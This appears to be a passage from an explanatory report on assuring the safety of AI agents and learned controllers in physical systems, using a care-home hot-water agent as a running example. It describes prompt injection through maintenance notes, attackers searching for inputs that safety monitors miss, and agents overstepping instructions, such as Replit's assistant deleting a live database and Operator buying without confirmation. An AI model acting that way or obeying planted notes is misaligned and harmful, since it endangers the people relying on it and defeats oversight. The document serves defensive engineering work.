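| Too long | The flush is still running when staff unlock the showers |
| Stopped early | The flush ends before the furthest pipes are hot |

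A table of component failures would easily miss the mistimed flush, because water at 60 °C is safe at three in the morning and dangerous at seven. The analyst uses these entries to derive the constraint that water above 45 °C must never reach an unlocked shower. The constraint does not refer to notes, units or models, and it covers causes nobody has thought of.

This makes the third step manageable, but the fourth, like the failure table, has no definite end, because a scenario can begin with anything the agent reads. Even a small system takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. If an agent can write and run its own programs, the list of commands it can send is also endless, so the analyst must instead list what the valves and motors can receive.

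Recent applications have extended the control structure to the people and companies around a model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats modifying a language model as a control action that, like a valve command, could be wrong, late or missing, so the analysis also covers silent updates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a related constraint for frontier AI. If a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were calibrated for, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. In the care home, this constraint would apply to a new model that had learned to reset alarms.

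Engineers have also begun to use language models to fill in those scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to the analysis tools. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls, results that mix up model versions, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An agent's safety case could thus have the same kinds of fault as the agent.

STPA produces requirements, not probabilities. It can show that one misunderstanding is enough to scald a resident, but not how often that will happen.

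### Moving the camera, changing the words

Researchers have measured how much small changes affect robots that run on vision-language-action models. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) starts from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test has 10,030 variants, each run once, on models trained only on the original tasks.

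The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The first two models come from *LIBERO-Plus*, and the third is a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Camera moved | Robot starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

Progress within about a year was large but uneven. ΔWAM completed 98.2% of the original tasks but failed two in five when the camera moved. The best competing model's success rate on camera changes was 14.9 percentage points higher.

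Suppose a cleaner knocks the camera on a robot's workstation out of position. The camera still works, so no component has failed, but every picture it takes now differs from the training pictures. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved, and to 1.1% for one group of camera changes. The knock is a single initiating fault that affects every task until someone notices.

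Training can reduce this kind of weakness once developers know about it. Adding images from other camera positions raised success under camera changes to 74.7%, but success from the normal position fell to 78.7%. A better method showed the model the same scene from different viewpoints and trained it to choose the same action each time. The model then succeeded 87.2% of the time with the camera moved and 94.2% of the time with it in the normal position. Such training helps with changes that developers think to include, but listing every possible change to a room is no easier than listing every possible misleading note.

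These tests are also far too small to show that a model meets the thresholds in safety standards. If a model completed all 10,030 variants, the result would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about three in 10,000, and only for that mixture of simulated changes.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to assess language-model agents. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One required web searches and file handling, and the other simulated customer service for an airline. Their twelve measures cover four properties:

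- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it runs.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task five times and averaged the following score over all tasks:

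*C* = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, as does one that always fails. One that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low across all the models. Where a model allowed it, the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the server. One successful trial of the heating agent would therefore say little about the next run, even with the same note.

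Most models handled failed tools and altered data formats well. Many still had trouble with reworded instructions, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. For the care home, sensitivity to wording is the worse weakness, because the wording of a note changes every day.

Overall, reliability scores rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved a great deal. Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better, but on the web-search tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund, a numerical error much like the one in the care home.

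Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the combined score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their 26 customer-service tasks were too few to measure catastrophes that happen once in a million. Another language model judged which actions broke the rules, so the safety scores also depend on that model's reliability.

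### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If agents failed at a steady rate, as valves do, engineers could apply their existing failure-rate arithmetic to them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed something close to this, using data from METR. METR gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

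Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*),

which is the formula for a valve that survives *t* hours. One possible reason is that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that gets one wrong rarely recovers. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has one chance in four of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

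If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 50% horizon should be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. Early evidence was fairly close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a difference of about four times. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported differences of four to six times. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, though METR later corrected an error in its method that affected such estimates.

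Data from real work deviate in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents completed 35% of those.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for one that falls over time. The value of *k* was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The two curves differ greatly for short tasks. For an agent with an 80% horizon of four hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 11 minutes, and a *k* of 0.6 implies about 82 seconds.

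METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses another curve, which gives the horizon for a success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls. This curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR does not report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short.

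An agent's measured failure rate can fall over the length of a task even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a constant failure rate in each group. The agent tends to fail sooner on the hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy group, and the overall failure rate falls. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. METR's data are consistent with it. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

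In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) used repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance of completing a two-hour task, because e^(−λ*t*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^(−2λ*t*). This holds even for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the rate fell during a task, the chance that both short runs succeed would be lower than the chance of completing the long one.

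Zhao found no sign of that in METR's data. For five leading models in the older data set, the short runs did better, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear.

Some evidence suggests that a minute of human work is not a steady unit of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for these systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A constant rate is a convenient approximation for the whole suite, but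 nobody has shown that it holds for any particular task, which safety engineers would need.

### From failed tasks to harm

The constant-rate model does at least make a rough comparison with safety standards possible. An agent with an 80% horizon of *T* hours has a failure rate of

λ = −ln(0.8) / *T* ≈ 0.22 / *T* per hour of human work.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, based on METR's tasks. Stronger models have appeared since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam, a critic of such forecasts, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that puts the horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, and contrasts it with much shorter horizons on real work at OpenAI and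 Google.

| Tasks | 80% horizon | Failures per hour of human work | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's extrapolation for the best models | 30–40 hours | About 0.006 | About 6,000 |
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours | 0.056 | 56,000 |
| Research at OpenAI, as adjusted by Naam | 16 minutes | 0.84 | 840,000 |
| Research at Google | 9 minutes | 1.5 | 1.5 million |

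The exact horizon makes little difference to the comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would leave the second row between about 24,000 and 130,000 failures per million hours. To reach one failure in a million hours, an agent would need an 80% horizon of about 223,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. The horizons are measured in hours of human work. Agents typically work several times faster, so their failure rate per clock hour is higher.

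But the table counts failed tasks, and most failed tasks hurt nobody. If the heating agent gives up and leaves the valve alone, it has failed its task, but the showers stay cool. At 0.056 failures per hour, the agent would meet a limit of one harmful event in a million hours if no more than one failure in 56,000 were harmful. Whether that is plausible depends on what the agent can control, and METR's software tasks provide no evidence either way.

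Harm can also come from tasks that count as successes. The heating agent reached its target, confirmed it and closed the job. A robot arm that puts a plate on a shelf and knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove may likewise get full marks if the test checks only the plate. The rate of harm therefore has two parts:

*h* = *f* × *d* + *s* × *u*,

where *f* and *s* are the rates of failed and successful tasks, *d* is the share of failures that do harm, and *u* is the share of successes that do. Better agents reduce *f*, but *s* rises as they complete more tasks, and with it the second term unless *u* falls too.

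Agents have done damage in both ways. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test that checked only whether the item was bought might have recorded Operator's purchase as a success.

### An attacker does not choose at random

All these rates describe normal use, in which nobody is trying to make the agent fail. A failure probability weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can choose inputs regardless of how common they are.

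Suppose only one maintenance note in a billion would make the heating agent send scalding water to the showers. If technicians write two notes a day, that should happen about once in 1.4 million years. But someone who knows such a note and can write in the log can cause it at any time.

An attacker with access to the same model may find a working note quickly by testing wordings on a copy. If one deliberately misleading note in 100,000 works, 300,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one that does. At ten attempts a second, that takes a little over eight hours. The same note may then work in every building whose agent runs on that model, so one discovery could defeat thousands of agents whose failures had seemed independent.

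Attackers have more opportunities with robots, because text and objects in a robot's surroundings are also inputs. Anyone who can put up a sign, stick on a label or speak near a robot may be able to influence what it does. Tests that vary the inputs at random are a poor guide to this danger, just as random bit flips were a poor guide to deliberate ones.

To include attacks in the probability of a fault, an analyst would have to estimate how often they happen. That frequency depends on who wants to harm the residents, what they know and how easy the last attack was, and it can jump when someone publishes a method. Testing the agent doesn't reveal any of this. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability measures, so an agent can score high and still be vulnerable to them.

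The containment reading of the criterion avoids this problem because the analyst assumes the attack has succeeded and limits the chance that somebody then gets hurt.

### What official guidance advises

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the advice with partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

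The agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and language models can produce plausible but false information. They also list the risks that a model's input may contain hidden hostile instructions and that a model may become less accurate as conditions change.

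The guidance separates kinds of AI by where operators typically use them. Small predictive models may run close to the machinery, for example to spot an unusual vibration. Language models usually belong in the business network, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agencies encourage operators to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. Where AI does take part in control, they recommend:

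- limiting its active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop
- providing a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation
- testing for effects on safety, including delays, before use
- requiring vendors to disclose the AI in their products and to let operators disable it
- asking vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

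In the care home, the agent would receive a copy of the plant's readings and propose a new temperature. A caretaker would then decide whether to change the valve. A caretaker who knew that showers should run at about 43 °C would probably reject 52 °C, but one who had approved hundreds of correct proposals might not look closely. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, including their own senses. Here, a caretaker who held a thermometer under one shower would have found the mistake before anyone stepped in.

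## Can a simple safeguard or a proof carry the number instead?

A caretaker with a thermometer is a safeguard, but a caretaker is slow and can get distracted. Under the containment reading of the criterion, the controller may send any command, and engineers build a similar check into the machine. The probability threshold then applies to the check, which can be much simpler than a neural network.

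### Safety without predicting the accident

Sandia's safety engineers had a similar problem after 1968. They had too few accidents to check the limit of one detonation in a million accidents, and too many possible kinds of accident to analyse them all. Weaver recounts that the engineers began to study how components behave in abnormal conditions and found the results shocking. In a fire, circuit boards meant to keep electricity away from critical parts could melt and make new connections.

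Within two years they had a design philosophy that relied on four principles instead of accident statistics:

- Isolation: a barrier keeps energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation.
- Incompatibility: the only way through the barrier opens to a signal so unusual that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce it.
- Inoperability: if the accident is severe enough to destroy the barrier, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails first, and for good.
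- Independence: the weapon has several such safety subsystems, and none relies on another.

With the first three, safety depends on how a few parts behave, which engineers can test, and much less on how the bomber crashed. The number comes from independence: Weaver writes that it is often impossible to show that one device is reliable to one in a million, but two independent subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents reach that figure together. About 3,000 trials of each subsystem without a failure would support the one-in-a-thousand figure.

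The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. In 1961, before these principles existed, a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of its bombs from detonating. A Sandia engineer later wrote that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms.

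The same principles would suit the hot water in the care home. A thermostatic valve at each shower, set to 45 °C and out of the agent's reach, would provide isolation. If staff needed hotter water to flush the pipes, they could open a bypass with a physical key, which the agent could not do even if it misread a note. A second device could block the pipe permanently if the valve failed and the water got too hot.

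Unlike a fire, an agent might find the right signal. If the care home replaced the key with a numeric code and someone typed it into the maintenance log, the agent could read the code. The weapon designers avoided the equivalent mistake by not storing the signal in the weapon until its crew deliberately arms it.

### A simple controller in reserve

A weapon is safe when it does nothing, which is what it does for almost its entire life. A car or an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its safeguard must be able to take over the controls. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its first purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on dangerous equipment. It works like this:

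1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying out that command.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If it could not, the switch hands control to a backup, a simple controller that engineers can analyse completely.
5. In some designs, the learned controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the safe region again.

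Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its backup system brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers a metre between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes while the nearest obstacle is at least 11 metres away. The designer adds some distance in case the controller accelerates the vehicle during that tenth of a second. The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

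The backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover the machine. The learned controller is unrestricted inside that region, so a backup that can recover from more states gives it more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backups and calculate during operation which of them can recover it from its current state. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and its learned controller had more freedom than a single backup would have allowed.

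*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller verifiable. A manufacturer could therefore use the pattern with a network that nobody understands.

### How often may the safeguard miss?

Let *r* be the rate of unsafe commands and *q* the probability that the safeguard fails to stop one. The rate of harm is then at most

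*h* = *r* × *q*.

If the controller sends one unsafe command every 1,000 hours and the target is one harmful event in 10 million hours, the safeguard can miss at most one unsafe command in 10,000, because 10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

By the 3/*p* rule, a direct test of the whole machine would take 30 million hours without a failure, while a test of the safeguard alone would take 30,000 unsafe commands without a miss. Waiting for the controller to produce those commands would also take 30 million hours, so testers save time only by sending unsafe commands on purpose. The result is then valid only if their commands are at least as hard to catch as the controller's own. This is easy to arrange for a thermostatic valve, which responds only to water temperature, but testers of a monitor that looks for pedestrians would have to find 30,000 scenes like the ones the controller will get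 wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way around this for very simple monitors. The assessor estimates the probability *P* that the monitor has any design flaw that could make it miss a failure, rather than how often it misses. If *F* is the controller's rate of unsafe failures, the rate of undetected failures is at most *F* × *P*.

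This multiplication is valid even if the two channels fail on the same inputs, as two networks tend to do because some inputs are hard for both. Whether a monitor contains a flaw is settled before any input arrives and has no effect on whether the controller fails in the next hour. The formula also conservatively assumes that a flawed monitor misses every controller failure.

*P* is a degree of belief, not a frequency that anyone can count. Evidence for a low *P* could include a proof that the monitor's code meets its specification, good reasons to trust the specification, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 1,000 a modest claim for a simple monitor. But if the belief is wrong, every machine that uses the monitor has the same flaw.

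The formula also needs a term for whatever the controller and the monitor share, such as a sensor or a power supply:

*h* ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*,

where *M* is the rate of unsafe failures from shared causes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the controller's unsafe commands comes from a broken sensor that the monitor also uses. *M* is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target in the example, and no improvement to the monitor's logic will reduce it.

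Shared parts can be hard to notice. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had sent correct commands to the fuel pumps, but the commands never arrived. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and it did not detect that they had. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have added this rule to prevent false alarms.

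They conclude that a monitor should check a property taken from the safety argument for the whole system, such as how fuel is distributed between tanks, rather than whether each component meets its own requirements. For the care home, that property is the temperature of the water at an unlocked shower.

### When the safeguard causes the danger

A safeguard that acts needlessly can also do harm. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument screens went blank. The aeroplane really was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated any such rate as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset.

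That monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the match between the monitored property and the real danger separately, as something that can be reliable but not perfect. They would also set the permitted rate of false alarms according to the consequences of each one. A needless fuel warning takes up a few minutes of the crew's time, but a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind.

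Nuclear weapon designers faced a similar conflict, which Weaver calls the "Always/Never" problem. Every device that prevents an accidental detonation can also prevent an intended one. In the late 1950s, the US Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads for this reason.

### A better controller can make the machine less safe

The simple formula treats *q* as a property of the safeguard alone, but *q* also depends on which unsafe commands the controller sends. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in a driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They saved five versions of a neural network at successive stages of training and ran each on 2,400 trips. They then replayed the crashes with a monitor that used laser measurements and hand-written code to trigger emergency braking. The table shows three versions in heavy traffic.

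| Version of the network | Crashes per km, network alone | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The extra training had removed many of the mistakes the monitor could catch and left more of those it could not. An engineer who measured the monitor with the second version and assumed it would do as well with the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate across all traffic conditions by 39%.

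These cars were far worse than any on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result still shows that a manufacturer who retrains a network cannot reuse the old value of *q*. Terrosi and colleagues recommend assessing the controller and the monitor together after every change, which requires much of the testing that the safeguard was supposed to make unnecessary.

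A monitor that is very probably perfect does not have this weakness. If it catches every unsafe command, it also catches those from the controller's next version. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor missed at least 24% of the crashes in every case, so nobody could have claimed that it was very probably perfect. The formula therefore works best where the unsafe condition is simple enough to check without error, such as a temperature, pressure or speed beyond a set limit.

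### Letting the safeguard use the network's output

Detecting an obstacle is harder than measuring a temperature. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safeguard finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

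*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they derived a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The safeguard cannot tell a pedestrian from a bin, but it does not need to, since the car should hit neither.

The safeguard also cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it stops the car for objects that are not in the way. A neural network can detect lanes, but safety standards bar the safeguard from using such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues work out when it might do so anyway. They draw a graph of which functions depend on which, and distinguish three cases:

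- The safeguard may use an output that neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor results from it. They put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then mislead the network and the safeguard together.
- They exclude outputs that result from obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

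In simulation, they made the network miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The network's lane information thus made the safeguard much less obstructive without causing a collision. In a test in another simulator, the safeguard gave the planning software the location of the missed obstacle instead of stopping the car at once. The car completed 29 of 39 trips.

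In exchange, the network's faults can now affect the safeguard. Suppose that lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed, and that each fault spreads to the next function with probability one half. Bansal and colleagues' formulas then give a 75% chance that the car does something unsafe with no safeguard, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. They point out that neither design was claimed to cover a double failure, since a car that cannot detect its lane is in danger anyway. In their view, assuming that lane detection works is like assuming that the brakes work.

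The comparison with brakes is weak, because engineers know from service records how often brakes fail but don't know the rate for lane detection. The two functions could also fail together, since in the tests both outputs came from one network that processed the same camera and laser data. Low sun or a wet road could spoil both outputs at once, even if neither feeds into the other. Unless the maker can show that the two functions fail independently, the FAA's rule on single failures would require the designer to assume the double failure that the proof leaves out.

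The proof is also valid only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car. These conditions hold in much motorway driving, but not when a child runs into the road.

### A safeguard with a service record

The best field evidence for this kind of design comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter jet. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

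This is a strong record for a safeguard that overrides an unreliable controller, in this case a pilot who has become disoriented or lost consciousness. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The system also acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so it does not disturb a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

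The system's demonstrated reliability is still far below what the safety standards require. Before the air force installed it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That record supports 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than about one pull-up in 560. The 98% estimate implies that it misses one crash in 50, 200 times the miss rate allowed in the example above. It still saves lives, and its misses are rare because pilots rarely need it. If a controller flew at the ground once a day, the same system would fail to prevent a crash about every seven weeks.

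Safeguards around learned controllers have less of a track record. In April 2026, AI agents steered the X-62, a modified F-16, to intercept another aircraft. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School also tested safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. A handful of test flights can show that such rules work in principle, but that is too few to establish a low failure rate.

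### What the backup has to be able to do

The Simplex pattern assumes that the backup can always bring the machine to a safe state. For a factory valve, that may mean closing it. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying, for instance by returning it to level flight, and somebody or something has to land it later. A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power mid-step, so its backup must finish the step and regain balance, which takes working motors, sensors and a controller that is no longer very simple.

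ISO/IEC's report on AI in safety systems warns that a monitor must also act while a safe state is still reachable, because inertia can carry a machine into danger after the backup has taken over. The faster or heavier the machine is, the earlier the monitor has to act, and the more often it will act unnecessarily.

Designers can reduce needless interventions by measuring the situation more precisely, but for many machines that requires a neural network. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), some essential perception tasks can only be solved with machine learning. A laser scanner can detect a solid object in front of a car but not whether a traffic light is red, and no simple sensor can identify the tissue a surgical robot is about to cut. A learned monitor could do both, but it is likely to share some of the controller's mistakes.

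One response is to monitor the network's inputs instead of the outside world. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines three monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. One rejects images taken outside the approved operating conditions, another rejects those unlike the training data, and the third rejects those the network will probably get wrong. Each caught dangerous errors that the others missed, so their combined benefit was nearly the sum of their separate benefits. But each also rejected some images the network would have handled correctly, and each added monitor made the system available less often.

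A very strict safeguard can cancel the benefit of the controller it protects. According to ISO/IEC's report, a learned controller inside very tight limits behaves like the limiter. The factory would do as well with the limiter alone. Perception Simplex came close to this in the test with the obstacle in the next lane, where the car was safe but completed one trip in ten.

### A safeguard that has to work every day

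Engineers often design a protective function for rare demands. Suppose a shut-off valve fails on one demand in 1,000 and its designers expected one demand a year. On average, there would be one accident in 1,000 years. If the owner puts an agent in charge of the process and the agent lets the pressure rise too high once a day, the same valve, with the same certified failure probability, allows an accident every 2.7 years on average.

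The true figure could be worse, because a valve that closes every day wears out sooner than one that closes once a year. The valve would also fall under the hourly limits of IEC 61508, so the old assessment would no longer apply.

The owner can protect against this by counting interventions. If the design assumes one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and the safeguard has acted ten times in the past 1,000, the argument has failed even though nobody has been hurt. The plant can then restrict the agent or switch it off until engineers find out why. This check takes little extra work because the safeguard already records every time it acts. But it counts only the commands that the safeguard catches, and an attacker would look for commands it misses.

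### Proving things about a network

A proof is another way to avoid billions of hours of testing. Formal verification is a set of methods for proving that a program meets a specification for every input in a stated range. If the proof succeeds, the inputs in that range don't need to be tested.

The following example is small enough to do by hand. A network chooses the temperature of shower water from one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative:

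*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *b* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*), temperature = 30 + 10*a* + 10*b*.

The aim is to prove that the temperature never exceeds 45 °C. Neither *a* nor *b* can be greater than 1, so the temperature cannot exceed 50 °C, but that bound is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter one. If *x* is at least 0.5, then *b* is zero and the temperature is at most 40 °C. If *x* is below 0.5, then *a* is zero and the limit is again 40 °C. Together, the two cases prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

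Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that rules out most cases without examining them. Its best-known test used networks of that size from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could specify exactly what the output should be in a given situation.

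Networks that process camera images are much larger. Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such methods still require a lot of computation and do not scale to the networks in modern self-driving cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, also describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible.

The specification is another obstacle, and faster solvers would not remove it. Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image do not change the network's answer. This is useful against some attacks, but it guarantees nothing about the next image, and if the network's original answer was wrong, the proof shows only that it stays wrong under those small changes.

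Where a proof does exist, the engineer instead has to find the probability that an input falls outside the proven range or that a sensor reports it wrongly. The failure probability is at most this number, because every input in the proven range contributes zero in Pai's formula. If the proof covers all but one in 10,000 of the situations that a drone meets, it supports a failure probability of one in 10,000 per situation. To claim one in a billion, the engineer needs to know the operating conditions that precisely. The proof also applies only to the weights that the engineer analysed, so it does not cover a flipped bit or a retrained network.

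### Proving things about the machine

A machine's motion is usually easier to prove things about than the network that steers it. A barrier function assigns each state of the machine a safety margin, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the safeguard adjusts every command so that the margin never falls below zero, the machine cannot enter an unsafe state, whatever commands the controller sends.

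The margin has to account for the aircraft's future states as well as its present one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by repeatedly predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately, and taking the smallest margin along that path. The path must also end in a region where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.

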